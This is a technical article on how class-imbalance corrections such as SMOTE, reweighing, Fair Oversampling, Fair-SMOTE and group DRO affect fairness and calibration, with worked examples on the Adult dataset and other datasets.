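*Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams* (2023) describes the same mechanism in the Bank Marketing dataset, which records whether customers of a Portuguese bank took out a term deposit. Random oversampling added 11,788 positives, but only 15% of them came from the less privileged subgroup. *FairBalance* (2021) argues that equalized odds requires every group to have the same ratio of positives to negatives in the weighted training data. A perfect classifier is an exception, since it makes no errors in any group. Class-only correction cannot make unequal ratios equal, because it multiplies them all by the same number.

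### The extra unfairness is mostly false positives for men

Multiplying everyone's odds by 3.18 has the same effect on decisions as keeping the original probabilities and lowering the threshold from 50% to 1 / (1 + 3.18), or 23.9%. Rebalancing by copying or reweighting examples has exactly this effect if the model estimates probabilities perfectly, while SMOTE has approximately this effect.

The new threshold lies between the base rates of men and women. Before the correction, a model that used only a person's sex would have labelled everyone a low earner, which is useless but treats both sexes alike. After the correction, it would label every man a high earner and every woman a low earner.

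Real models have more information, but sex, or features that reveal it, still affects how much other evidence a person needs. Suppose the other features separate high from low earners equally well for both sexes, with an AUC of 92%, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio follows a bell curve in each class. The results would be:

| | Men, before | Women, before | Gap | Men, after | Women, after | Gap |
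|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio needed for "high earner" | 2.3 | 8.2 | – | 0.72 | 2.6 | – |
| True positive rate | 72% | 48% | 24 points | 88% | 70% | 18 points |
| False positive rate | 8% | 2% | 6 points | 20% | 7% | 13 points |

After the correction, the model can label a man a high earner even if his features are slightly more typical of low earners, while a woman still needs features clearly more typical of high earners. The model finds more high earners of both sexes, and the gap in true positive rates between men and women narrows, but the gap in false positive rates more than doubles.

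Dablain and colleagues' logistic regression follows this pattern. Its true positive gap fell from 31.9 to 27.0 points, while its false positive gap rose from 7.3 to 37.8. For the support vector machine, the true positive gap hardly changed (31.1 to 32.6), but the false positive gap rose from 6.7 to 29.3, an increase that accounts for about 94% of the rise in average odds.

The real increases are much larger than those in the invented example, so unequal base rates probably do not fully explain them. Most high earners are men, and low-earning men may resemble high earners more closely than low-earning women do, for instance in marital status.

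Who these errors harm depends on how the label is used. They harm women if a lender uses it to offer credit, because low-earning men get offers that similar women do not, but they harm those men if a tax authority uses it to decide whom to audit.

### The effect depends on the model

In *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (2021), Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies tested four ways of balancing the classes in the Adult dataset: random undersampling, random oversampling, SMOTE and a variant of SMOTE that clusters the data first. With logistic regression, the true positive rate rose from 42% to between 70% and 74%. The difference in true positive rate between the sexes also rose, from 24 points to between 34 and 37, and the demographic parity gap rose from 21 points to between 33 and 37.

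They conclude that all four methods damage fairness, but the average odds gap they report rose only with SMOTE and fell slightly with the others. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest, so the other two measures are safer evidence. For undersampling, a true positive gap of 36 points and an average odds gap of 9 would mean women's false positive rate was 18 points higher than men's. The model could not then have labelled men positive so much more often than women.

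In a second experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues applied SMOTE to three kinds of model. On Adult, the true positive gap between the sexes changed as follows:

| Model | Before SMOTE | After SMOTE |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 24 points | 37 points |
| Support vector machine | 24 points | 52 points |
| Random forest | 17 points | 16 points |

SMOTE changed the random forest's predictions less than those of the other two models. The forest's true positive rate rose from 51% to 61% and its false positive rate from 6% to 7%. The logistic regression's true positive rate rose from 42% to 70% and its false positive rate from 7% to 25%.

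There were 15 combinations of data, group and model, counting race on Adult, sex and race on COMPAS, and race in a US survey of medical care. The true positive gap grew in 11 of them and shrank in four, three of which involved random forests. Chakraborty and colleagues' claim that SMOTE "consistently" increases bias is therefore a little too strong.

Chakraborty and colleagues' results also disagree in places with those of Dablain and colleagues. Using the same data and method, one team found that logistic regression's true positive gap grew by 13 points, and the other found that it shrank by five. Chakraborty and colleagues turned continuous features such as age into categories, and such differences in data preparation may affect the results as much as SMOTE does. Both teams found a large increase in unfairness on the Adult dataset for logistic regression and support vector machines, but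 they disagree about which errors produced it.

### Tweets and biographies

Subramanian and colleagues varied class imbalance and class-group association separately, which the datasets above do not allow. They took tweets with happy or sad emojis, removed the emojis, and trained a small neural network to predict which kind each tweet had contained. The protected feature was whether the author was Black or white. They measured performance with an F-score averaged over the two classes. They measured fairness as 1 minus the average gap between the two groups in true positive and true negative rates, so 1 is perfectly fair.

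In one experiment, 80% of the happy tweets came from Black authors and 80% of the sad ones from white authors. The researchers then made happy tweets 70%, 80% or 90% of the data. They compared a standard model with class-weighted LDAM, which gives sad tweets more weight and a larger margin but ignores race. The last column applies the odds calculation to their data:

| Share of happy tweets | F-score, standard → class-weighted LDAM | Fairness score, standard → class-weighted LDAM | Difference in base rates if classes are balanced |
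|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 53 → 60 points |
| 80% | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.64 → 0.61 | 44 → 60 points |
| 90% | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.70 → 0.62 | 28 → 60 points |

Correcting the imbalance improved the F-score but made the model less fair, and both effects were larger when the classes were more imbalanced. The odds calculation predicts this pattern. When 90% of all tweets are happy, 97% of tweets by Black authors and 69% of tweets by white authors are happy. Balancing the classes changes these shares to 80% and 20%, which widens the gap from 28 to 60 percentage points.

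When the researchers balanced the classes themselves and kept the same association, a standard model scored 0.61 for fairness, close to the 0.62 of the corrected model. When they removed the association as well, it scored 0.87. Each setting had its own test set, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the unfairness came from the association and that class imbalance had partly hidden it.

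Not all their results fit the calculation. In another setting, Black authors wrote 18% of the tweets in both classes, so there was no association between race and class for the correction to enlarge. Class-weighted LDAM was still the least fair method they tested.

They also trained models to tell surgeons from nurses in the online biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues had collected. About 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women, but the classes were fairly even, at 59% and 41%. Balancing them would change the difference in base rates between men and women by only one percentage point, from 79 to 80. Even so, the most biased methods were LDAM, with and without class weights, and the focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples. Plain class weighting was not among them. LDAM's larger margins and the focal loss's emphasis on hard examples may therefore create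 unfairness in some way other than by changing the odds.

### Studies in health care look more favourable

Intharah and colleagues found five studies of group differences in PubMed. Four reported smaller gaps after oversampling, and one had mixed results. This evidence is limited because AI systems screened the studies by title and abstract, and each record was checked once. But it shows that the result on the Adult dataset is not universal.

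Some studies of patients are hard to interpret because the researchers changed several things at once. *Ensemble learning to enhance accurate identification of patients with glaucoma* reports that the model with the lowest disparities across demographic variables combined two logistic regressions. For one, the researchers used SMOTE near the class boundary, and for the other they removed examples whose class differed from that of their neighbours. The low disparities could be due to the resampling, to combining two models, or to both.

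In *The prediction of all-cause mortality in end-stage kidney disease patients*, training the same kind of model on oversampled data lowered sensitivity (the true positive rate) by 2.73% and raised specificity (the true negative rate) by 6.20%. Almost every subpopulation moved in the same direction, as expected if correcting only for class imbalance mainly moves the threshold for everyone. Whether the gaps between groups narrow then depends on how much each group's rates change.

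### Rebalancing inflates predicted risks

Another reason many statisticians object to class-only correction is that it distorts the model's probabilities. If a model is calibrated, about 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk have the outcome. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, using data from 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, 20% of whom had a malignant one. They trained logistic regressions on the original data and on data corrected by random undersampling, random oversampling or SMOTE.

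None of the corrections improved the ranking of patients, and the AUC was 79% to 80% with or without them. But all of them made the predicted risks much too high. The calibration intercept is the amount one would have to add to the logarithm of the predicted odds to make the risks right on average. It was 0.06 without correction and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it.

These numbers match the odds calculation. The training data had 4.2 benign tumours for each malignant one, and the natural logarithm of 4.2 is 1.44. Correction multiplied the odds by about the imbalance ratio, so the model would estimate a risk of about 32% for a woman whose true risk was 10%. In simulations with a 1% event rate, where the ratio is 99, the intercept was −4.5 or lower.

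The corrections raised sensitivity from about 30% to between 69% and 75%, but lowering the uncorrected model's threshold to 19.2% had a similar effect. If a doctor wanted to refer women whose predicted risk was above 30%, the inflated predictions would lead to so many unnecessary referrals that using a corrected model would be worse than referring no one.

Unequal base rates make this a fairness problem too. If the model fits the resampled data well, balancing the classes in the Adult dataset raises the average predicted probability of high earnings by about 28 percentage points for men and 17 for women. Anyone who used those probabilities directly would overestimate both sexes' chances of high earnings, and men's by more.

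Later studies mostly support the objection. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) used ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and invited researchers who had published models to retrain them, changing only the class balance. SMOTE lowered the AUC by about one point, and random over- and undersampling changed it even less. All three made the predicted probabilities less accurate. Andersen and colleagues also cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which standard recalibration could not fully correct the probabilities.

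*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) partly defends SMOTE. On five public datasets with random forests and gradient boosting, SMOTE increased the typical difference between predicted and observed frequencies by only 0.9 points. Undersampling was far more harmful, raising the difference from 0.8 to 39.5 points on the dataset with an imbalance ratio of 70. Recalibrating the models afterwards removed much of the error and barely lowered the AUC. Both kinds of model are ensembles of decision trees, like the random forest whose fairness gap barely changed in Chakraborty and colleagues' tests. SMOTE may harm such models less than it harms logistic regression because it changes their predictions less.

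SMOTE may also improve ranking in weaker models. Intharah and colleagues cite a benchmark by Kovács on 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of decision trees from 81.2% to 88.1%. They found no such improvement in their own tests on stronger models. With random forests and gradient boosting, SMOTE made no significant difference to the AUC, and a tuned threshold gave a better balance between the accuracies on the two classes. With TabPFN-3.5, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables, SMOTE lowered the AUC by a median of 1.7 points.

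### When class-only correction helps or harms

If class-only correction works mainly by lowering the threshold, its effect on fairness depends on whose scores fall just below the original threshold. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, study a different remedy, adding synthetic examples to chosen cells, but one step of their argument applies here. When a model labels more people positive, the gap in true positive rates narrows if the newly labelled people include a larger share of the worse-served group's actual positives than of the other group's.

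In the invented version of Adult above, the change switches the prediction from negative to positive for 22% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, which narrows the gap in true positive rates. But it does the same for 12% of low-earning men and only 5% of low-earning women, which widens the gap in false positive rates.

Class-only correction can help when base rates are equal. Suppose 5% of each of two groups are positives, but the features are less informative for group B, with an AUC of 86% instead of 92%. With the same bell curves as before, balancing the classes gives:

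| | Group A, before → after | Group B, before → after | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 32% → 84% | 11% → 77% | 21 → 7 |
| False positive rate | 0.7% → 16% | 0.3% → 23% | 0.3 → 7 |

The average odds gap falls from 10.5 to 7 points, and the model finds seven times as many positives in group B. But it also produces many false alarms, more of them in group B. This trade-off would be worthwhile if the model's predictions led to a cheap follow-up test, but not if a false alarm led to an arrest.

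Class-only correction is most likely to do harm when the positive class is rare, the groups' base rates differ widely and false positives matter, as in the Adult dataset. It is also a poor choice whenever people will use the probabilities themselves, unless the developer recalibrates the model. Recalibrating by correcting the intercept lowers the probabilities again, so the developer must also lower the threshold to keep the extra true positives.

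A developer who needs only labels can check the likely effect of resampling beforehand by gradually lowering the uncorrected model's threshold and recalculating both gaps at each step. Neither Dablain and colleagues nor Chakraborty and colleagues included a lowered threshold in their comparisons, so their results cannot show how much of the unfairness on Adult came from SMOTE's synthetic examples and how much would have appeared with any method that labelled more people high earners.

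## How can training data be balanced for classes and groups at once?

A developer can balance classes and groups together by setting the size or weight of each combination of class and group, instead of each class. Most of these methods give every group the same base rate in the training data, which removes the association between class and group. They differ in whether they also equalize the sizes of the classes and the groups. With logistic regression and support vector machines, these methods have greatly narrowed the gap between men and women on the Adult dataset. Results with a stronger model were mixed, and there is little evidence that equalizing group sizes adds much.

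### What each method equalizes

The table covers six methods, each applied to the full Adult dataset. Ratio matching adds high-earning women until women's base rate equals men's. The other new methods are explained below.

| Method | Examples added | Class ratio | Group ratio | Base rates (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.18 | 2.02 | 30.4%, 10.9% |
| SMOTE (classes only) | 25,468 | 1 | 2.71 | 58.1%, 28.1% |
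| Oversampling women (groups only) | 16,458 | 3.84 | 1 | 30.4%, 10.9% |
| Reweighing | 0 | 3.18 | 2.02 | 23.9%, 23.9% |
| Ratio matching | 4,524 | 2.29 | 1.58 | 30.4%, 30.4% |
| Fair Oversampling | 25,468 | 1 | 1.58 | 50%, 50% |
| Equal cells | 42,086 | 1 | 1 | 50%, 50% |

Correcting one imbalance alone can worsen the other. Balancing the income classes with SMOTE makes women a smaller share of the data, and oversampling women makes high earners a smaller share, because most of the added women are low earners. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) reports a similar side effect in US mortgage data, where discarding records from the larger group until the groups were equal changed how common the outcome was, even though records were discarded without regard to it.

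Balancing only the groups does not help a model detect a very rare class. When Yalcin and colleagues did this with their bank records, logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine all detected no fraud.

### Reweighing removes only the association

Kamiran and Calders give every example in a cell the same weight:

weight = P(group) × P(class) / P(group, class)

Each combination of group and class has a weight equal to the share of the data it would have if group and class were unrelated, divided by its actual share. On the Adult dataset, the weights are 2.19 for high-earning women, 0.79 for high-earning men, 0.85 for low-earning women and 1.09 for low-earning men. After weighting, both sexes have a base rate of 23.9%, but high earners and women are each as rare in the data as before.

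Some training procedures can't use weights, so Kamiran and Calders also offer two ways to reach the same cell sizes by sampling. One duplicates and drops examples at random, and the other, preferential sampling, starts with the examples closest to the decision boundary. A third method, massaging, changes labels. On Adult, it would relabel 2,106 low-earning women as high earners and 2,106 high-earning men as low earners, choosing the people whose labels are least certain according to a preliminary model.

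In tests on the Adult dataset, a decision tree's rate of positive predictions was 16.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. With the sex column deleted, the gap was 16.7 points. Preferential sampling reduced the gap to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%.

Reweighing is now widely available to developers through AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit.

### Why equal base rates narrow the gap

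If men and women have the same base rate in the training data, a person's sex alone no longer helps the model predict income. The model should then require equally strong evidence for both. The next table uses the same assumptions as the earlier bell-curve example, with an AUC of 92% for each sex and a model that can make full use of a person's sex.

| Training data | Likelihood ratio needed (men, women) | True positive rate (men, women) | False positive rate (men, women) |
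|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2.3, 8.2 | 72%, 48% | 8%, 2% |
| Reweighing | 3.2, 3.2 | 66%, 66% | 6%, 6% |
| Ratio matching | 2.3, 2.3 | 72%, 72% | 8%, 8% |
| Fair Oversampling or equal cells | 1, 1 | 84%, 84% | 16%, 16% |

All four methods satisfy equalized odds here, but they affect people differently. Reweighing closes the gap partly by finding fewer high-earning men. Ratio matching leaves the results for men unchanged and finds more high-earning women. The last two methods find more high earners of both sexes but produce more false positives.

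Fair Oversampling has the same effect as using equal numbers of examples for every combination of class and group, because a group's size does not change the odds of each class within it. Making the groups equal in size can still help if one model has to serve groups that need different rules.

No choice of cell sizes can remove the conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity. With the rates in the last row, about 70% of the men labelled high earners would really be high earners, compared with 39% of the women given that label.

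A developer could get much the same effect by giving each group its own threshold. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) reports that group-specific thresholds beat oversampling on two financial datasets, in both overall and worst-group balanced accuracy. But the model's user must then know each person's group and apply that group's threshold, which the law may forbid. Kamiran and Calders designed their methods to use group membership only during training.

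### Fair Oversampling

Dablain and colleagues adapted SMOTE so that it equalizes the classes separately within each group. On Adult, their method, Fair Oversampling, works as follows:

1. It divides the data into the four cells and counts how many high earners each sex lacks. Men need 22,732 − 9,918 = 12,814 more, and women need 14,423 − 1,769 = 12,654.
2. It starts with the sex that needs fewer, here women. It runs SMOTE on the high-earning women alone until it has created 12,654 synthetic women.
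3. It then creates 12,814 synthetic men in a similar way.

The paper gives two versions of the last step. In the text, a man's neighbours come from all high earners, so he may be paired with a woman, but in the pseudocode they are all men. Dablain and colleagues say that pairing across the sexes reduced bias in their tests because it blurred the difference between men and women, so they probably used the version in the text. The pseudocode also subtracts the neighbour from the original example instead of the reverse, which would place the new point on the opposite side of the original from the neighbour. That may be a misprint, since the text says the method uses SMOTE's mechanics.

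Fair Oversampling adds exactly as many examples as SMOTE, but about half of them are women, compared with about 15% for SMOTE. On the Adult dataset, this reduced the average odds gap from over 30 points with SMOTE to 4.2 points for a support vector machine and 1.6 for logistic regression. Balanced accuracy was only 1.1 and 2.4 points lower, respectively, than with SMOTE.

The next table compares Fair Oversampling with reweighing and with Disparate Impact Remover, which alters the features. Each entry gives balanced accuracy, then the average odds gap in points. The gaps are averages of absolute values, so a gap that favours men cannot cancel one that favours women.

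| Dataset | Model | Reweighing | Disparate Impact Remover | Fair Oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Support vector machine | 76.7%, 6.4 | 72.6%, 43.8 | 79.4%, 4.2 |
| Adult | Logistic regression | 69.4%, 1.1 | 65.3%, 3.6 | 73.5%, 1.6 |
| German Credit | Support vector machine | 68.8%, 4.9 | 61.5%, 7.9 | 70.0%, 3.1 |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 61.0%, 6.8 | 63.9%, 7.9 | 71.4%, 5.6 |
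| COMPAS | Support vector machine | 64.5%, 3.5 | 66.1%, 5.0 | 66.8%, 2.5 |
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 66.7%, 2.9 | 66.8%, 8.4 | 66.7%, 2.8 |

Fair Oversampling had the smallest gap in five of the six cases. The exception was Adult with logistic regression, where the gap was 1.1 points for reweighing and 1.6 for Fair Oversampling (0.8 and 1.4 if opposite gaps can cancel). That difference is small enough to be chance, but reweighing's balanced accuracy was four points lower, which is too large a difference to be chance. Lower balanced accuracy would be expected from reweighing because it leaves high earners rare.

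These results do not show whether the synthetic examples themselves helped. A developer could reach the same balance without creating any records by giving high-earning men a weight of 2.29 and high-earning women a weight of 8.15. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) shows that oversampling by copying has the same objective, on average, as weighting. Dablain and colleagues did not test such weights, so the advantage over reweighing may come entirely from balancing the classes.

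Dablain and colleagues also tested the methods on more imbalanced data, which they made by removing examples from chosen cells. As the imbalance grew, the gaps increased more with Fair Oversampling than with some of the other methods. They think those other methods seemed fairer because models trained with them increasingly predicted the common class for everyone. In the most extreme cases on German Credit and COMPAS, models trained with reweighing or Disparate Impact Remover put everyone in one class.

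Fair Oversampling can also prepare data for models that are already trained to be fair. Dablain and colleagues tried it with three such models on each of the three datasets, and the average odds gap fell in six of the nine cases. On Adult, Fair Oversampling raised one model's balanced accuracy from 66.8% to 73.9%, while the gap barely changed, from 0.9 to 1.3 points. It reduced another model's gap from 10.5 to 3.3 points on Adult but increased it from 5.5 to 7.2 points on German Credit.

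### Fair-SMOTE

Chakraborty and colleagues went further with Fair-SMOTE, a method that adds synthetic records until every cell is as large as the largest. On the Adult dataset, that means 22,732 records per cell. The method creates each synthetic record by mixing a real person's values with those of two near neighbours from the same cell.

Chakraborty and colleagues say this preserves the associations between features, because it changes all of them by the same amount. Their pseudocode, however, determines separately for each column whether to change it and which value to use. A synthetic record could therefore list a woman as a wife in one column and divorced in another, although using close neighbours makes such combinations less likely.

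Fair-SMOTE then trains a logistic regression, switches everyone's recorded sex and removes the records of anyone whose prediction changes. Without balancing, 11% of the people in the Adult dataset fail this test. They are close enough to the decision boundary for the model's use of sex to change their prediction. Chakraborty and colleagues describe them as having biased labels, but the test doesn't check whether their labels are right.

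The table compares the results on Adult with those of SMOTE:

| Model | True positive rate, SMOTE → Fair-SMOTE | False positive rate, SMOTE → Fair-SMOTE | True positive gap between the sexes, SMOTE → Fair-SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 70% → 71% | 25% → 25% | 37 → 2 points |
| Support vector machine | 71% → 73% | 19% → 23% | 52 → 2 points |
| Random forest | 61% → 69% | 7% → 20% | 16 → 4 points |

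The logistic regression gives the clearest comparison, because its overall error rates were almost the same with both methods while the gap nearly disappeared. Chakraborty and colleagues report results only for the two steps together, so part of the improvement may come from deleting records.

Fair-SMOTE produced a smaller gap in true positive rates between groups than SMOTE did in 33 of 36 combinations of data, protected group and model, and about the same gap in the other three. It usually tied with two earlier fairness methods on this gap, but it more often found a larger share of the positives.

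On the Adult dataset, Fair-SMOTE reduced the logistic regression's accuracy from 83% on unmodified data to 73%, below the 76% from labeling everyone a low earner. Chakraborty and colleagues' conclusion that developers no longer have to give up performance to achieve fairness is therefore too strong. A lender who loses money on every false positive might not accept lower accuracy in exchange for fairness.

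### Do equal group sizes add anything?

Yalcin and colleagues compared equalizing the classes within each group with making all four combinations of class and group the same size. They used customers aged 50 and over as the protected group and balanced the data by discarding records. The smallest combination, older fraudsters, had 1,332 records, so making all four the same size left only 5,328 of the 900,000 training records.

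They measured fairness by dividing the share of older customers labelled as fraudsters by the share of younger ones, so 1 means equal shares:

| Model | Classes equal within each group | All cells equal |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.31 | 1.20 |
| Support vector machine | 1.27 | 1.17 |
| Random forest | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| Naive Bayes | 1.10 | 1.14 |

Equalizing the groups as well moved two models closer to 1 and two slightly further away. These figures may not hold for real customers. Yalcin and colleagues say they left the test data unbalanced, but the logistic regression's reported precision of about 77% is possible only if around half the test records were fraudulent. At the real fraud rate of 1.1%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 4%.

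They then searched for the best degree of balance, using three settings that correspond to group imbalance, class imbalance and the class-group association. Each runs from 0 (leave it as it is) to 1 (remove it completely). The best settings were:

| Model | Group imbalance | Class imbalance | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Support vector machine | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
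| Random forest | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

Every model did best with at least half of the association between class and group removed, but none did best with all four combinations of class and group equally represented. The search also adjusted the decision threshold, which can substitute for class balancing and may explain why logistic regression needed no class balancing.

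The exact settings are not very reliable. The search used 5,000 records, and a random sample of that size would include only about seven older fraudsters. Yalcin and colleagues also tested each setting on data with the same balance as its training data, so the test was easier for some settings than for others.

### Generating new records

A generative model learns the patterns in a cell and produces new records that follow them, whereas SMOTE combines neighbouring records. Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024) compared four generative models and a version of SMOTE in *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness*. They combined each generator with four ways of balancing the data, then trained a boosted decision tree classifier without the sex column.

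One of the four methods, CART, uses decision trees to build a new record one column at a time. For each column, a tree finds real records that resemble the new one in the columns already filled in, and CART draws a value from them. The other three methods are a statistical model of how the columns vary together and two kinds of neural network.

The table shows the range across the five generators on the Adult dataset. The gap here is the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates, so it is twice the average odds gap.

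| Balancing | Reported AUC | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 12.2 |
| Classes equal within each sex | 76.7% to 80.4% | 11.6 to 15.5 |
| Groups only | 75.4% to 76.8% | 11.6 to 16.0 |
| Ratio matching | 76.6% to 78.0% | 7.9 to 13.7 |
| Equal cells | 76.6% to 81.4% | 12.2 to 16.9 |

Ratio matching reduced the gap with four of the five generators, while equal cells reduced it with none. Panagiotou and colleagues suggest that ratio matching did better because it needs far fewer synthetic records, which are sometimes unrealistic.

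Ratio matching may also have narrowed the gap by making the model identify fewer high earners. The reported AUC appears to be balanced accuracy, since it almost equals plain accuracy on the Dutch census data (81.7% and 81.9%), where the classes are nearly even. If so, the true positive rate on Adult fell from about 66% to 59% in the case with the smallest gap.

These results are much less favourable to equal cells than those of Chakraborty and colleagues, probably partly because there was less unfairness to remove. On unmodified data, the boosted trees had a true positive gap of 6 points, compared with 17 to 24 for Chakraborty and colleagues' models. Those models could use the sex column and had less detail on other features, such as age, so they may have relied more on sex. The two studies also created their synthetic records differently, and only Fair-SMOTE deleted records near the boundary.

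CART gave the highest reported AUC on Adult and was the fastest. It took 1.3 seconds to learn from the data and produce 10,000 records, compared with 19 seconds for SMOTE and 216 for the slower neural network. Replacing all the training data with synthetic records worked badly. A neural network designed to produce a fair dataset reduced the classifier's accuracy on Adult from 86.8% to 53.9% and barely changed the gap.

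Researchers have since built fairness into tree-based generators too. *TABFAIRGDT* (2025) presents one that creates records column by column, as CART does, and changes how it samples from the trees to make the data fairer.

### Balanced examples in a prompt

With a language model, a developer can balance the examples in the prompt instead of a training set. Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, tested this on Adult with GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now an old model:

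| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Larger of the true and false positive gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 22.3 points | 32.0 points |
| Both sexes and both classes equally | 73.1% | 16.9 points | 18.8 points |
| Women only, both classes equally | 73.3% | 15.8 points | 18.6 points |
| Women only, all low earners | 72.3% | 15.6 points | 19.1 points |

Balanced examples improved both accuracy and fairness compared with no examples. Hu and colleagues emphasise that using only examples of women helped further, but the added benefit was small, and the last column hardly changed.

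In a second test, they changed only the recorded sex in the examples. Relabelling a set of women as men raised the demographic parity gap from 14.5 to 22.7 points, and relabelling a set of men as women lowered it from 20.3 to 16.8. The model seems to have responded partly to the word for a person's sex, not only to what the examples showed about women's incomes. Each result came from a single set of examples, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

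The benefit may not extend to other tasks, since Aguirre and colleagues found no reliable improvement from balanced examples.

### Small cells and many groups

Synthetic examples cannot supply information that the real ones lack. After Fair Oversampling, 88% of the high-earning women in the Adult dataset are synthetic, about seven for each real woman. If every combination of class and group is made the same size, the share is 92%, about twelve for each real woman. Records made by combining neighbouring ones can't represent kinds of high-earning women whom the survey missed. Likewise, a rate estimated from 25 people is no more reliable after a developer expands their data to 2,500 records.

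Weights have the same limitation, and a flexible model can memorise the few heavily weighted examples, as the large networks did with the photographs of blond men.

The problem gets worse as developers consider more attributes. Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of cells, so two classes and five attributes give 64 cells. The Adult dataset would then have an average of 763 people per cell. With ten attributes, it would have 2,048 cells and an average of 24 people per cell, and many cells would be empty.

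Dividing each class by just two attributes can leave some cells with very few records. Panagiotou and colleagues divided the Adult dataset by income, sex and race (white or other), and found fewer than 200 high-earning women who were not white. Making all eight cells the same size would require at least 50 synthetic records for each of these women. Equal cells widened the gap between the groups with four of the five generators, while ratio matching narrowed it with all five, from 20.5 points to between 16.2 and 19.9.

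Chakraborty and colleagues had better results when they used Fair-SMOTE to equalize the sizes of eight cells, one for each combination of class, sex and race. The gap in the logistic regression's true positive rate fell from 24 to 5 percentage points for sex and from 15 to 3 for race. But they measured the two gaps separately, so the model could still have performed much worse for women who were not white than for everyone else.

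Balancing the combinations of class and group also cannot restore distinctions that a developer has removed from the labels. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) examines student records with more than two outcomes. Oversampling every combination of outcome and group did not make up for the information lost by merging the outcomes into two classes.

### When the labels are wrong

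All the methods that add or reweight examples keep the original labels, including any wrong ones. If a company rejected many qualified women, oversampling the women it hired would raise women's base rate, but the rejected women would still be labeled unsuitable. If the company held women to a higher standard, the synthetic examples of hired women would all resemble those who met it, and a model could learn to apply that standard to future applicants.

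Massaging changes labels, but it uses a model trained on the company's own decisions to select which ones. It would change the label to "hired" for the rejected women who most resembled the company's usual hires, and those women might not be the best qualified.

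## How can the training objective protect rare classes and rare groups together?

A developer can change the loss instead of the training data. The simplest change is to give rare cells more weight, but in a large neural network the effect of the weights fades once the network fits every training example. Other losses push the decision boundary further from rare cells or focus on whichever cell the model currently handles worst. These have raised accuracy on rare cells in most tests, though some work well only if the developer also stops training early or regularizes the network in another way.

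### Why extra weight stops working

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the class weights had no clear relation to the predictions. For an average test image, 82% of the networks with different class weights agreed on the label, compared with 78% of networks with the same class weights but different random starting points.

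Removing training images from one of the classes made the networks predict that class less often, and giving the remaining images extra weight did not correct this.

A simple example shows why. Suppose the nearest rare example is at 1 on a line, the nearest common example is at −1, and the model's score is s × (x − b), so the boundary is at b. With equal weights, the best boundary is at 0, halfway between them. If the rare class has 100 times the weight, the best boundary is at about:

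b = −ln(100) / (2s) = −2.3 / s

When s is 5, the boundary is at −0.46, much farther from the rare example than from the common one. But once the model classifies both examples correctly, it can always lower the loss by increasing s. At s = 50 the boundary is at −0.046, and at s = 500 it is almost back at 0.

Anything that keeps the scores small therefore preserves some of the effect. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, did this, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training without penalizing large parameters, did not. Early stopping also helps, and many developers stop early anyway. The language model BERT needed over 100 passes through the training data before its predictions settled, while developers usually fine-tune it for three or four. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained these findings mathematically in *Understanding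 the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

Weights for cells have the same problem. Sagawa and colleagues point out that logistic regression without regularization, trained on data it can separate, ends up with the same maximum-margin boundary whether or not rare cells have extra weight. For an idealised dataset in which 99.95% of the examples fit a shortcut, they also prove that a sufficiently large model will misclassify at least two-thirds of its worst cell, while a small model with cell weights will misclassify less than a quarter.

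Sagawa and colleagues got better results by discarding data. They cut every cell of the celebrity photographs down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on these had an error of 15.1% on its worst cell, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all the images with cell weights. Average error was about 11% for both.

In the earlier example of 3,000 photographs, a network that relied on sex had 300 exceptions to memorise, and one that relied on visible hair had 600. Cutting the four cells to equal size leaves 600 photographs. Sex still has 300 exceptions among them, but hair has only about 120, so relying on hair now requires less memorising. Reweighting the photographs cannot produce this change because it leaves the number of exceptions unchanged.

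### Group DRO trains on the worst cell

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst cell:

minimise, over models, the largest value over cells of (average loss in that cell)

Sagawa and colleagues gave a practical algorithm for this in 2019. It keeps a weight for each cell. After seeing an example, it multiplies the weight of that example's cell by e^(step size × loss), rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and then updates the model by an amount proportional to that cell's weight. Suppose four cells start with weights of 25% each, the step size is 0.1, and the loss is 2 on one cell and 0.5 on the others. After one example from each cell, the high-loss cell's weight is 27.9%, and it keeps growing until the model improves on that cell.

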